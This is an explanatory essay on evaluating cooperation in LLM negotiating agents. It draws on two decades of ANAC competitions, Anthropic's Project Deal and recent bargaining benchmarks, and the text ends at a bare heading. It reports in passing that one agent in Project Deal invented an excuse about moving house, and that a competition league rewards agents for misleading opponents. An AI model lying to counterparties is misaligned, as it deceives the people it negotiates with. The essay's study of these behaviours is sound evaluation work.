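# What two decades of automated negotiation research teach about evaluating LLM agent cooperation

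## Automated negotiation and the evaluation of LLM agents

Automated negotiation is bargaining in which at least one party is an agent, a computer program that makes, accepts and rejects offers by itself. Researchers have worked on such agents since the 1980s, and since 2010 have entered them in a yearly tournament, the Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC). Large language models (LLMs), the text-generating systems behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT, now bargain as well, over prices, supply contracts and second-hand snowboards. Evaluating how well or how cooperatively they bargain means choosing scenarios, opponents, scores and points of comparison. The ANAC community has made those choices every year, mostly for programs far simpler than an LLM, and has published the agents' code and the results.

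### A negotiation over salary and office days

*[COMP25] The Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC) 2025 Challenges and Results* (Aydoğan, Baarslag and colleagues, 2026) describes a scenario from the 2025 competition where a job candidate bargains with employers over two issues, salary and the number of office days. A simplified version with one employer introduces the basic terms. Suppose there are three possible salaries and three options for the number of office days per week, which makes nine deals. Each party has a utility for every deal, a number from 0 to 1 that measures how good the deal is for that party. The candidate cares more about office days (weight 0.7) than salary (0.3), and the employer cares more about salary (0.6) than office days (0.4). On each issue, a party scores 1 for its favourite option, 0.5 for the middle one and 0 for the worst, and its utility is the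 weighted sum of the two scores. The table gives the candidate's utility first and the employer's second.

| Salary | 1 office day | 3 office days | 5 office days |
|---|---|---|---|
| €50,000 | 0.70 / 0.60 | 0.35 / 0.80 | 0.00 / 1.00 |
| €55,000 | 0.85 / 0.30 | 0.50 / 0.50 | 0.15 / 0.70 |
| €60,000 | 1.00 / 0.00 | 0.65 / 0.20 | 0.30 / 0.40 |

A scenario consists of the possible deals and both sides' preferences over them. In the usual set-up, as Lin, Kraus and colleagues (2012) define it in *Genius*, both parties know which deals are possible, but each knows only its own utilities.

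Meeting in the middle on both issues, at €55,000 and three office days, gives each side 0.50. Both sides do better at €50,000 and one office day, because the candidate gives way on salary, which matters more to the employer, and gets their way on office days. Unlike the midpoint, this deal is Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other deal is better for one side without being worse for the other. Five of the nine deals are Pareto-optimal (the top row and the left column), so Pareto optimality rules out wasteful deals but doesn't determine how much each side gets.

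Each side also has a reservation value, the utility it receives if there is no deal. Say the candidate has another job offer worth 0.40 and the employer another applicant worth 0.25. Only three deals then give both sides more than their reservation values: €50,000 with one office day, €55,000 with one, and €55,000 with three.

To reach an agreement, agents commonly follow the alternating offers protocol. One party makes an offer, and the other accepts it, makes a counteroffer or walks away. In a job negotiation, the candidate might open with €60,000 and one office day, and the employer might answer with €50,000 and five. Each has to guess what the other cares about from the offers it makes. If the candidate keeps lowering the salary request but never moves on office days, the employer can infer that office days matter more to the candidate. Researchers call such an estimate of the other party's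 preferences an opponent model.

A negotiation also has a deadline, after which both sides fall back on their reservation values. Jonker, Aydoğan and colleagues (2017) point out in *Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC)* that without one, an agent could try a huge number of proposals to learn the other side's preferences. From 2011, the two agents in an ANAC session shared three minutes of real time. Neither could predict how long the other would take to reply, so neither could predict how many offers were left. An agent could easily propose nine deals in three minutes, but the largest scenario that came with the early competition software had over 7,000,000 possible deals. Some scenarios also add a discount factor, which reduces the utility of a deal as time passes.

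### From agent marketplaces to a yearly competition

*Deals Among Rational Agents* (Rosenschein and Genesereth, 1985) modelled promises between agents with different goals and showed that communication lets them coordinate on some mutually beneficial deals that they could not reach otherwise. An early trial with real users took place on October 30, 1996, when about 200 people at the MIT Media Laboratory spent six hours trading mugs, books and boxes of chocolates through software agents. *A Real-Life Experiment in Creating an Agent Marketplace* (Chavez, Dreilinger and colleagues) describes the system, Kasbah. A seller gave the agent an ideal price, a lowest acceptable price and one of three strategies. The "anxious" strategy lowered the price at a constant rate over the day, and the "greedy" one held it high until near the end. Agents could send two messages, a question about the other's current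 price and an offer, and an accepted offer bound both sides.

Jennings, Faratin and colleagues (2001), in *Automated Negotiation*, observed that in most existing models agents exchanged only proposals and reactions to them, so an agent could not justify its position or persuade the other side to change its own.

The idea of a contest came from auctions. The first Trading Agent Competition, in July 2000, drew 18 participants, whose programs played travel agents buying flights, hotel rooms and entertainment tickets for their clients. In *The 2001 Trading Agent Competition*, Wellman, Greenwald and colleagues (2002) justified the contest by arguing that how well one strategy does depends on the others, so results are fragile when a single designer writes all of them. This applies equally to bargaining. Their own dummy agent's standing fell substantially over the preliminary rounds of 2001, as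 most rivals revised their code while its code stayed the same.

Negotiation research had a related weakness. Before ANAC, according to Jonker and colleagues, researchers presented individual agents and claimed improvements on the strength of rather specific examples. Groups at Delft University of Technology and Bar-Ilan University built a shared platform, GENIUS, with a common stock of scenarios, agents and analysis tools, and held the first ANAC on it in 2010. Baarslag, Aydoğan and colleagues (2015), in *The Automated Negotiating Agents Competition, 2010–2015*, counted 7 teams in that first year and 24 in 2015. By 2025 the total had passed 850 participants over 16 editions. That figure is cumulative: the 2025 edition itself had 142 researchers in 42 teams. (The official report on 2025 calls it the 15th edition in the abstract and the 16th in the conclusion. It was the 16th; ANAC (2026)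 counts the 2027 edition as the 18th.)

The organisers kept changing the task. They added reservation values in 2012, learning from earlier sessions in 2013, utilities that are not simple weighted sums in 2014 and three-party negotiations in 2015. In 2019, agents no longer knew even their own utilities and had to work from a partial ranking of deals (Aydoğan, Baarslag and colleagues, 2020, *Challenges and Main Results of the Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC) 2019*).

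The competition added leagues for the board game Diplomacy and for bargaining with people in 2017, and for supply chains and the party game Werewolf in 2019. The 2026 edition had three leagues. The main league now rewards agents partly for misleading their opponents, the supply chain league has them manage simulated factories, and the human-agent league has them negotiate with people.

The main league also changed software. NegMAS's year-by-year register, *ANAC Competition*, lists GENIUS from 2010 to 2019, its successor GeniusWeb from 2020 to 2023, and NegMAS from 2024. NegMAS is a Python platform that Mohammad, Nakadai and Greenwald introduced in *NegMAS*. Many of the older agents still run on it, some in AI-translated versions, which is useful for testing an LLM because anyone can read these opponents' strategies.

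### Negotiators built on language models

Agents that negotiate in natural language predate today's LLMs. In 2017 Lewis and colleagues trained neural networks on dialogues in which people divided a few objects, and in 2018 He and colleagues did something similar for haggling over second-hand goods. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026) lists both among the field's benchmarks. General-purpose LLMs later made this special training unnecessary. In 2023 Abdelnabi and colleagues tested models of the GPT-4 class on a multi-party exercise of the kind used in negotiation courses. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) reports, in its summary of that work, that the models could already negotiate to a meaningful degree and that the ability carried over to variants of the game.

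Tests from 2024, on models that are now several generations old, found worse results. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) reports that the models in a study by Davidson and colleagues often accepted dominated offers, meaning offers worse for them than an available alternative, and did not stick to consistent goals.

Newer agents rarely fail to reach a deal, but they can be slow. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) had LLM agents bargain with each other over supply contracts and compared them with the behaviour game theory predicts for fully rational parties. The LLM agents agreed in 98.9% of negotiations and realised 95.4% of the value that trade could create. But they took 2.98 rounds on average, compared with 1.25 for the rational benchmark. When the study accounted for the value lost to delay, the agents kept 66.2% of the value, compared with 96.4%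 for the benchmark.

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) is the closest modern counterpart to the Kasbah trial. In December 2025 the company's model Claude interviewed 69 employees about what they wanted to sell and buy. Their answers went into prompts, the written instructions that LLM agents start from. Each employee's agent then bargained with the others in a chat channel without consulting the employee. The employees exchanged the actual goods after one run, in which the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

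The two markets differ first in language. A Kasbah agent could ask for a price or name one. An LLM agent can give reasons, plead and promise, which Jennings and colleagues found missing in 2001, but it can also make things up. While arranging a day out with a colleague's dog, one agent in Anthropic's market falsely said it had replied late because it was busy moving into a new place. ANAC has begun to allow this kind of talk. Its *Call for Submissions* for the 2026 human-agent league adds free text to ordinary alternating offers and lets teams build an agent just by rewriting an LLM's prompt.

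A classical agent's strategy is written in its code, whereas an LLM agent's behaviour depends on both the model and the prompt, and the effect of a given instruction is hard to predict. Some employees in Project Deal asked their agents to bargain aggressively, but Anthropic found no statistically significant effect on whether their items sold, on the prices they got (after allowing for their higher asking prices) or on what they paid as buyers. An instruction to talk like an exasperated cowboy, however, was followed thoroughly. A test result therefore applies to a model under a particular prompt and may not hold under others.

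ANAC agents also come from separate teams, whereas two LLM agents that represent different people may well run on the same model. In two of the four parallel markets in Project Deal, every person's agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's frontier model. This comes close to self-play, in which an agent negotiates with a copy of itself, and good results in self-play may not carry over to negotiations with other agents. In the other two markets, each person was randomly assigned Opus or the smaller Haiku 4.5. Across the four markets, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average for the same item than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. The median price was $12.

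Finally, LLMs have broad prior knowledge. A classical agent in the job negotiation starts from the list of possible deals and its own utilities. An LLM has read a lot about jobs and will presume that candidates like high pay and few office days. This helps when the presumption is right but misleads the LLM when the scenario's hidden preferences are the opposite. An LLM may also have seen test material in its training data. *[Re] Benchmarking LLM Capabilities in Negotiation through Scoreable Games* (2026) mentions this problem, called leakage, among the faults that can invalidate a benchmark. ANAC's agents are obvious candidates for leakage because they have been public since 2010.

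### What cooperation means in bargaining

The older literature tends to define cooperation by an agent's objective. Lin and colleagues call agents cooperative if they try to maximise joint utility, the sum of the parties' utilities, and noncooperative if they try to maximise their own. This definition is workable when a designer has written the objective into the program, but an evaluator of an LLM agent must rely mostly on its behaviour. Cooperative behaviour includes three things that can occur separately: finding deals that are good for both sides, not taking advantage of the other side, and keeping agreements.

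Finding good deals is largely a matter of skill. Two entirely selfish agents would both gain by moving from €55,000 and three office days to €50,000 and one office day, but they can fail to notice that option without either of them behaving badly.

Taking advantage is different. Suppose the candidate works out that the employer will accept anything above 0.25, and holds out for €55,000 and one office day. The candidate then gets 0.85 and the employer 0.30. Joint utility has dropped from 1.30 to 1.15, but the deal is Pareto-optimal, so it would pass a test of Pareto-optimality alone. It is debatable whether this is exploitation or ordinary firm bargaining, but it would be much more clearly exploitation if the candidate had secured the deal by inventing a rival offer.

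ANAC gives little guidance on where to draw the line, because most of its prizes reward an agent's own utility. Baarslag and colleagues concluded that between programs "it does not pay to be too nice", since noncooperative agents exploit nice ones. Evaluators also can't rely on the losing side to complain. Employees in Project Deal rated the fairness of individual deals almost the same whether Opus (4.05) or Haiku (4.06) had bargained for them, on a seven-point scale where 4 was neutral.

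A high score can even come from an agent that never gives anything. In the 2019 Diplomacy league, which Aydoğan and colleagues analysed, the agent Oslo A beat every rival in the mixed round. It asked other players to support moves it was going to make anyway, and bugs in its code kept it from ever accepting a proposal. In the round where it played alongside copies of itself, the copies made no deals.

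Bargaining is a good test of both skill and restraint because the parties' interests conflict only in part. An agent can show skill by finding deals that are better for both sides, and restraint by not taking advantage of the other party. When agents haggle over a single price, their interests are almost completely opposed. Every price that both sides would accept is Pareto-optimal, so a market like Kasbah can show whether agents close deals and who profits from them, but not whether they would discover a trade between issues, such as salary and office days.

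Whether an agent keeps its agreements is harder to measure. An alternating-offers session normally ends when one side accepts. The platform credits both parties with the utility of the deal and neither can then break it, so an agent that would cheat at the first opportunity scores the same as one that never would. To tell them apart, the rules have to separate agreeing from performing. For example, the employer who has agreed to one office day must still be able to demand three. ANAC's supply chain league partly does this, since its agents sign contracts and pay penalties if they fail to fulfil them, but an agent that delivers may only be avoiding the penalty.

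## Choosing scenarios and rules of exchange

An evaluator must first choose which negotiations to run, and that choice alone can change the agents' ranking. The 2011 ANAC final is a good example, because *Evaluating practical negotiating agents* (Baarslag, Fujita and colleagues, 2013) reports each finalist's score in each of the eight scenarios, along with four numbers describing each scenario.

### What makes a scenario hard

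The simplest measure of a scenario is its size, the number of possible deals. In a large scenario, a random offer is unlikely to be Pareto-optimal, so an agent has to search for one that is. But with thousands of deals to choose from, an agent can also reveal its preferences through its offers without conceding much.

Opposition measures how far the parties' wishes conflict. Plot every deal as a point, with one party's utility on each axis. The point (1, 1) would satisfy both parties completely. Opposition is the distance from (1, 1) to the nearest possible deal:

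opposition = minimum over all deals of √((1 − U₁)² + (1 − U₂)²)

In the job negotiation from the previous section, the nearest deal is €50,000 with one office day, worth 0.70 to one side and 0.60 to the other, so opposition is 0.50.

The third number is the mean distance to the Pareto frontier, which is the distance from each deal to the closest Pareto-optimal deal, averaged over all deals. It is 0.12 for the job negotiation. When the value is high, most deals are wasteful, and an agent that searches carelessly will probably end up with one of them.

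The discount factor d sets the time pressure. A deal at time t, where t runs from 0 at the start to 1 at the deadline, is worth its original utility times dᵗ. If d is 1, waiting does not reduce a deal's value. In the Laptop scenario d was 0.424, so a deal lost 35% of its value halfway to the deadline and 58% by the deadline.

| Scenario | Deals | Opposition | Discount factor | Mean distance to frontier | Worst agent's score as % of best |
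|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nice or Die | 3 | 0.840 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 24% |
| Laptop | 27 | 0.160 | 0.424 | 0.295 | 84% |
| Company Acquisition | 384 | 0.117 | 0.688 | 0.121 | 92% |
| Grocery | 1,600 | 0.191 | 0.806 | 0.492 | 87% |
| Amsterdam Trip | 3,024 | 0.223 | 1.000 | 0.254 | 80% |
| Camera | 3,600 | 0.219 | 0.891 | 0.450 | 82% |
| Car | 15,625 | 0.092 | 1.000 | 0.136 | 82% |
| Energy | 390,625 | 0.445 | 1.000 | 0.149 | 5% |

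In six of the eight scenarios, the worst agent scored at least about 80% of the best agent's score. The exceptions, Nice or Die and Energy, had the most opposition. Size doesn't explain their wider gaps between agents, since Nice or Die is the smallest scenario and Energy the largest. In Nice or Die, the parties can get 0.30 each, or one can take 1.00 and leave the other 0.16. In Energy, an electricity distributor and a large customer negotiate how much the customer will cut its consumption in each of eight time slots.

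Two scenarios are thin evidence, and a single agent accounts for much of the spread. ValueModelAgent never accepted an offer worth less than 0.7 to it, so it could not accept the even split in Nice or Die. It came last in both high-opposition scenarios and last overall. Over the other six scenarios, however, it averaged 0.793, just behind the 0.797 of the overall winner, HardHeaded. Dropping two scenarios would have moved it from eighth place to second. (Nice or Die and Energy still separate the agents most if ValueModelAgent is left out, but the worst scores rise to 53% and 63% of the best.)

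An evaluator who uses only low-opposition scenarios will find little difference between most agents, and may miss an agent that cannot settle for a modest deal. These scenarios are still useful for testing whether agents find good trades. It makes sense to include both low- and high-opposition scenarios and publish the results for each one, since an average hides how results differ between them.

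### Where ANAC got its scenarios

Each of the 18 teams in 2011 submitted a scenario along with its agent, because the organisers wanted to get a good spread of characteristics and keep their own biases out. ANAC (2012) again asked teams for both.

There is no sign that any team in the 2011 final gained an advantage by writing a scenario to suit its own agent. None of the eight finalists got the best score in its own team's scenario, and BRAMAgent came last in the one its team had written.

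The organisers kept the scenarios secret until the qualifying round. The finalists then saw the detailed results and had two weeks to improve their agents, but the scenarios also changed, so tuning an agent to the old ones would not have helped. The rules also prohibited agents from recognising a scenario and looking up the opponent's utilities. Organisers can check a program for this by reading its code, but they can't do the same with an LLM that may have seen the scenario in training.

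Later organisers gained more control by writing the scenarios themselves. Fujita, Aydoğan and colleagues (2017), in *The Sixth Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC 2015)*, describe ten scenarios in five sizes, from 5 to 65,536 possible deals, with a more competitive and a more collaborative version of each size. In four of the five pairs, both versions had the same discount factor and reservation value, so an evaluator could attribute a difference in results to the level of conflict between the parties. The 2011 collection did not allow this because its scenarios differed in all these respects at once.

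### What the yearly changes exposed

Most years, the organisers also dropped an assumption that earlier agents had relied on. In 2011 they introduced discounting, which made a deal worth less if agents held out until the last seconds. IAMhaggler2011 came third overall but won Laptop and Company Acquisition, the two scenarios where a deal lost value fastest.

Scenarios began to include outside options in 2012, in the form of reservation values, the utility an agent receives if there is no deal. Agents then had to judge when to walk away. In half of the 2014 scenarios the reservation value was 0.75, so even a decent deal could be worse than none.

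The 2014 edition also dropped the assumption that utility is a weighted sum over issues. Aydoğan, Jonker and colleagues describe the replacement in *A Baseline for Non-Linear Bilateral Negotiations*. Each party has a list of weighted constraints, such as "issue 1 is between 1 and 4 and issue 2 is between 2 and 3". A deal's utility is the total weight of the constraints it satisfies. A small change to one issue can break several constraints at once, so utility jumps up and down instead of rising smoothly towards the best deal. The agents could not see the constraints and could only ask for the utility of one deal at a time, in scenarios with 10¹⁰, 10³⁰ or 10⁵⁰ deals.

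This made it hard for an agent to find a deal that was good for itself, even without considering the opponent. Agents with general search methods did well. The winner, AgentM, used simulated annealing, which starts from some deal and keeps making small random changes, occasionally moving to a worse deal to avoid getting stuck.

ANAC's *CFP* (2019) notes that most of the literature had presumed that an agent knows its own utility function. The partial rankings of 2019 put agents much closer to an LLM agent's position. People who ask an assistant to sell a snowboard don't supply a utility function, and the agents in Anthropic's Project Deal worked from an interview. If such an agent gets a poor deal, it may have bargained badly or misunderstood its user. A test that puts exact utilities in the prompt can only detect bad bargaining.

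The supply chain league, whose game mechanics did not change between 2024 and 2025, provides a rough comparison for what happens when the task stays the same. Every year since 2020 the finalists had beaten the previous year's winner, but in 2025 the 2024 winner of one of the two tracks was still the top performer.

### Linked deals: the 2025 main league

Aydoğan, Baarslag and colleagues (2026), in *[COMP25] The Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC) 2025 Challenges and Results*, describe the 2025 main league, in which one agent, the centre, negotiates with several others, the edges, one after another. Each negotiation follows the alternating offers protocol. The centre's final utility depends on the whole set of deals, so the value of one deal depends on the others.

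In the Job Hunt scenario, the centre is a candidate who ends up with the best offer collected. Suppose the first employer agrees to €50,000 and one office day, worth 0.70 to the candidate. That 0.70 becomes the candidate's reservation value in the second negotiation. A second deal worth 0.65 would add nothing, and the candidate can hold out for 0.85 without risk because the first offer is still available.

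The Target Quantity scenario is less forgiving. A buyer wants a total of, say, ten units of a product, and utility falls gradually to zero as the total moves above or below ten. Buying six from the first seller works very well if the next seller will supply four but poorly if nobody else will sell, and the buyer has to decide before knowing which will happen.

Some agents treated each deal as the last. Others estimated the probability of later deals and weighted the outcomes accordingly, and at least one assumed in some situations that everything would go to plan. Looking ahead is difficult because there are so many combinations. With nine possible deals per employer, plus no deal, three employers give 1,000 combined outcomes and ten employers give ten billion. Several agents ran into what the organisers call a memory explosion, which was the biggest challenge of the league.

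| Agent | Score as centre | Score as edge | Final score | How it treated later deals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RUFL | 0.714 | 0.084 | 0.399 | Estimated probabilities with a depth-limited search tree |
| SAC Agent | 0.733 | 0.064 | 0.399 | Ignored them |
| UFunAtAgent | 0.686 | 0.078 | 0.382 | Ignored them |

SAC Agent tied for first place and UFunAtAgent came third even though both ignored later deals, which the organisers argue limits an agent's performance. SAC Agent used reinforcement learning to decide how fast to concede, which may have made up for its lack of foresight. A high score in this league is therefore weak evidence of foresight, though the result doesn't prove that foresight is useless. The rankings were not very stable either, since UFunAtAgent was eleventh of the twelve finalists in the qualifying scores on ANAC's *ANL 2025* (2025).

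Scores differed far more between roles than between agents. All three agents scored around 0.7 as centre and below 0.1 as edge, and the final score is the average of the two. If an evaluator gave one model the centre role more often than another, the difference in their scores would mostly reflect the role.

Linked deals would be a good test for LLM agents. The rule "you keep the best offer" fits in one line of a prompt, and with three employers an evaluator can compute the best plan by checking every combination. Memory would not be the obstacle at that size, so a failure would be stronger evidence of poor planning than it was in the original league.

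### Rounds, clocks and private information

ANAC's early editions limited negotiations by clock time, which rewards quick computation as well as good bargaining. Gahboninho, second in the 2011 final, picked random offers above a target utility instead of working out which of these the opponent would like best. This was fast, so it could make a very large number of offers.

For an LLM agent, a clock would also measure how busy the provider's servers are and how long the model reasons before answering, so LLM benchmarks tend to count rounds instead. In *From Chats to Markets*, Liu, Gu and colleagues (2026) allow 20 rounds in AgenticPay, their benchmark of buying and selling, and reduce the score by 1% for each round after the first. The models they tested stopped after 3 to 7 rounds on average, so delay lowered their scores by only about 2% to 6%. AgenticPay therefore applies very little time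 pressure compared with the Laptop scenario.

If the number of rounds is fixed and both sides know which is the last, whoever makes the final offer can force the other to choose between that offer and no deal. This was hard to plan under ANAC's clock because the number of offers was unpredictable. An evaluator who uses rounds can get the same effect by drawing the limit at random and not announcing it.

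The rules also determine what the parties know about each other. In 2011, the ANAC organisers did not tell agents even the order in which their opponent ranked the options on any issue, and gave them no probabilities to start from. An LLM is difficult to put in that position because it has prior knowledge about things like salaries. Replacing the issue names with neutral labels restores the original test but makes the scenario less realistic. Running both versions would show how much of a model's success comes from reading the opponent's offers and how much from general knowledge.

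### Keeping binding offers apart from free text

Classical agents exchange only formal offers, so there is never any doubt about what they have agreed. In a chat, a buyer who writes "I've seen these go for 80" could be making an offer, dropping a hint or commenting on the market. An evaluator then needs people or another LLM to decide whether the parties reached a deal and at what price, and any mistakes in those judgments affect the scores.

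*Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* solves this by giving its agents separate actions for sending a message, making an offer at a stated price, accepting or rejecting the other side's offer, looking up past market prices, waiting and quitting. Messages can contain anything but are not binding. A deal is made only when one side accepts the other's formal offer. Suppose the buyer's limit is 100, the seller's cost is 60, and the seller accepts a formal offer of 75. The buyer gains 25 and the seller 15, which are 62.5% and 37.5% of the surplus of 40. The program computes these shares from the log without a judge model.

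Five models, all now old, bargained over the same 600 items in every pairing and in both roles, for a total of 15,000 negotiations. For 400 of the items, the buyer's limit was above the seller's cost. For the other 200, the limit was below the cost, so any deal would lose money for at least one side and the right outcome was no deal.

OpenAI's o3 did best in both roles. When trade was worthwhile, it took 47.2% of the surplus as a buyer and 77.0% as a seller, and it had the highest deal rates, 98.0% and 95.6%. As a seller it opened at about three times its cost, while the other models opened at about twice theirs, and then came down quickly. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash conceded fastest as a buyer and got both the smallest share (24.3%) and the fewest deals (86.4%), so conceding quickly did not help to close deals in this environment. The prompt recommended aggressive opening offers to every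 model, so the ranking may partly reflect how well each model followed that advice.

When no worthwhile deal existed, sellers rarely accepted a loss, with averages between 0% and 2.3%. But against o3 as the buyer, GPT-4.1 accepted a loss in 11.5% of cases and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 9.5%. Since each seller's average covers five opponents, practically all of these two models' losing deals came from negotiations with o3. A benchmark in which a good deal always exists would have missed this, because an agent can do well on it by agreeing to almost anything reasonable.

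The room for agreement in each scenario also affected the ranking. Gemini 2.5 Flash got 17% of the surplus when the buyer's limit was in the lowest fifth and 30% when it was in the highest, while o3's share ranged only from 44% to 50%. Expensive items tend to leave more room between the seller's cost and the buyer's limit, so a weak strategy can still do tolerably well on them.

Automatic payoffs can also serve as a training signal, but a badly chosen one reinforces the wrong behavior. The same study trained two small Qwen3 models, first on examples of negotiations and then by reinforcement learning against GPT-4.1. The examples made the larger model more selective as a seller. Its deal rate against GPT-4.1 fell from 97.3% to 49.3%, while its share of the surplus rose. Reinforcement learning then raised the deal rate to 99.0% and returned the share to about its original level. The utility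 part of the reward was zero both for walking away and for making a deal at a loss, so it did little to train the model to distinguish between them.

Formal offers don't capture everything that matters. In a small test, Liu and colleagues had a scripted buyer offer the full asking price but add an outrageous clause, such as a right to refunds for a century, in the accompanying text. The formal part of the contract had no field for such a clause, so it would not have affected the score. The two models tested as sellers, GPT-5.4 and Qwen3-VL-32B, consistently refused. Even so, an evaluator should either state that only the formal terms count or check the text as well.

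### How LLM benchmarks choose their scenarios

Recent benchmarks differ a good deal in where their scenarios come from and what the parties can trade. *TradeWar* (Kong, Yang and Hou, 2026) is the furthest from a single sale, simulating trade between countries.

| | Bilateral trade | AgenticPay | TradeWar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | 2,332 Craigslist and Amazon listings, with randomly drawn limits | Four kinds of business, with product images and hidden preferences | Six invented countries |
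| Subject | One price | Price plus terms such as delivery time or length of lease | Tariffs and shares of trade |
| Parties | Two | Two or more | Six |
| Time limit | 10 rounds | 20 rounds | Five simulated years, with talks once a year |

AgenticPay's 160 tasks combine four settings (online shopping, food delivery, ride-hailing and apartment rental) with eight market structures, from one buyer and one seller to many of each. As with the paired scenarios of 2015, an evaluator can change one feature and keep the setting. The tasks also include terms other than price, so they allow trades between issues, which the bilateral-trade environment does not. For instance, a landlord may gain more from a longer lease than the tenant loses by agreeing to it.

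The models timed out in at most 8.2% of tasks, but their deals achieved on average only 57% to 67% of the greatest possible joint gain. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored 42.3 out of 100 on the benchmark's main measure.

Average scores fell further, from 36.4 to 30.7, when there were more buyers or sellers. Liu and colleagues attribute this to weak reasoning about markets, but part of the drop may come from how AgenticPay scores deals. When several pairs are possible, it compares each deal with the best deal that any pair could have made, so two agents who are a less valuable match can't reach the full score even if they negotiate perfectly.

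AgenticPay's utilities are also simple sums, so for any term on a sliding scale, such as the length of a lease, the best joint result is always at one end of the scale. An agent could find the best contract by learning to push every such term all the way towards whoever cares more about it. This shortcut was not available in the non-linear scenarios of 2014.

After countries agree on a deal in TradeWar, the program checks whether the terms are valid and then simulates the deliveries. If a country has promised more than it can produce, its customers receive less than they agreed. Deals also affect third parties. For example, giving one supplier 30% of a market leaves the others to share 70%. The final score combines growth, inflation, unemployment, trade balance and how far each country met its supply targets.

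Kong and colleagues conclude that the agreement rate is a poor guide to the value of agreements. Their plain prompted agent agreed in 75% of cases and scored 57.1, while their adaptive agent agreed in 85% and scored 68.8. The conclusion is reasonable in principle, but these results only partly support it, because ranking the five agents they compared by agreement rate gives the same order as ranking them by final score. All of the LLM agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small, old model, and the same team designed both the benchmark and the winning agent.

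The way they varied conditions is more useful for other evaluators. They ran the same agents in a normal world, one with an energy crisis and one with technology controls, and swapped which agents played which countries. The energy crisis lowered the plain agent's score by 42.3% and the adaptive agent's by 25.3%. Changing one condition like this is a modest version of what ANAC did from year to year.

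### Published cases and generated scenarios

Some LLM evaluations borrow exercises from negotiation courses or write new ones in the same style, as Abdelnabi and colleagues did with their scoreable games, which other groups have since reproduced. Teaching cases are useful because experienced people designed them to contain trades that beginners overlook, and because human results are often available for comparison. But a well-known case is likely to leak into training data, perhaps along with the teaching notes that explain the best deal. How much this inflates scores is unknown.

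The risk depends on what the model could have memorised. In the bilateral-trade environment, some listings come from a public 2018 dataset, but the private limits are drawn afresh, so remembering a listing doesn't reveal what the other side will accept. A teaching case usually has fixed payoffs, so a model that has memorised them knows how much the opponent values each issue. A direct test would keep the story but swap the numbers, so that the issue that mattered most to one party now matters least. This should hurt the performance of a model that remembers the answer but have little effect on one that understands the case.

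Generating scenarios by program largely avoids the problem and supplies as many as an evaluator can run. After the 2014 competition, Aydoğan, Jonker and colleagues generated 108 non-linear scenarios and ran five of the best agents on them in 21,600 negotiations. The agent DoNA, which had placed second in the competition on individual utility, came last of the five. It chose its strategy using only the discount factor and the reservation value, but the new scenarios varied the number of issues, the number of constraints and how many issues each constraint involved. DoNA also faced the best four opponents instead of the nine in the competition, so the new scenarios may not fully explain its drop.

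Aydoğan and colleagues acknowledge that their generator did not account for opposition, meaning that they did not distinguish scenarios in which one side's gain is the other's loss from those that reward collaboration. Opposition is the most important property of a scenario for evaluating cooperation, and random preferences will not produce a useful range of it. An evaluator can fix this by generating many scenarios, computing the opposition of each and keeping a balanced selection.

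Scenario generators also leave regularities that agents can learn. In the bilateral-trade environment, the seller's cost always lies between 60% and 90% of the item's lowest past price, which the buyer can look up. A model trained on thousands of these negotiations could learn this range without being told, and would then seem remarkably good at judging sellers' costs. Testing it on costs drawn from a different range would reveal that it was relying on this regularity.

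## Choosing what to score

At the end of a negotiation, an evaluator with access to both sides' preferences knows whether the parties agreed, on what, and what the deal was worth to each. All the metrics in this section are computed from these facts, yet they can rank the same agents in opposite orders. In the table, U₁ and U₂ are the parties' utilities, and r₁ and r₂ are their reservation values. The surplus is the largest total gain over the reservation values that any deal offers.

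| Metric | Formula | How it can be gamed or mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Deal rate | deals ÷ negotiations | Accepting anything gives a perfect score |
| Individual utility | U₁ | A good outside option raises it without any bargaining |
| Gain over reservation value | U₁ − r₁ | Exploiting weak opponents raises it |
| Joint utility | U₁ + U₂ | Giving in completely can raise it |
| Distance to the Pareto frontier | distance from (U₁, U₂) to the nearest Pareto-optimal deal | Insisting on one's own favourite deal usually gives a perfect score |
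| Nash product | (U₁ − r₁) × (U₂ − r₂) | Two losses multiply to a positive number |
| Nash distance | distance from (U₁, U₂) to the deal with the highest Nash product | Waste and unfairness look the same |
| Worse-off party's utility | min(U₁, U₂) | An even split scores well even if it is wasteful |
| Share of the surplus | (U₁ − r₁) ÷ surplus | A tiny deal counts as much as a huge one |

The job negotiation from the first section shows how these metrics differ. The candidate's reservation value was 0.40 and the employer's 0.25, which left three deals that both would prefer to no deal.

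| | €50,000, 1 office day | €55,000, 1 office day | €55,000, 3 office days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilities (candidate / employer) | 0.70 / 0.60 | 0.85 / 0.30 | 0.50 / 0.50 |
| Gains over reservation value | 0.30 / 0.35 | 0.45 / 0.05 | 0.10 / 0.25 |
| Joint utility | 1.30 | 1.15 | 1.00 |
| Distance to the Pareto frontier | 0 | 0 | 0.22 |
| Nash product | 0.105 | 0.0225 | 0.025 |
| Nash distance | 0 | 0.34 | 0.22 |
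| Worse-off party's utility | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Candidate's share of the surplus | 46% | 69% | 15% |

The first deal scores best on every metric except the candidate's own results. Of the other two, €55,000 with one office day scores better on joint utility and distance to the Pareto frontier, though the candidate takes nearly all the gain. The midpoint scores better on the Nash product, the Nash distance and the worse-off party's utility, even though it is wasteful.

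Leaving reservation values out of the Nash product would reverse the ranking of the two deals, with the lopsided deal scoring 0.255 and the midpoint 0.250. Ignoring them can also make individual utility misleading. In the ANAC 2014 scenarios with a reservation value of 0.75, an agent that refused every offer would have averaged a respectable utility of 0.75 but gained nothing over its reservation value.

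Another problem with joint utility is that it adds numbers that may not be comparable. ANAC's utilities run from 0 to 1 for both parties, so a party that barely cares about the outcome counts as much as one whose livelihood depends on it. Multiplying one party's utilities by ten would make that party dominate the sum. The Nash product, which John Nash proposed in 1950, would still rank the deals in the same order.

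### Nice or Die

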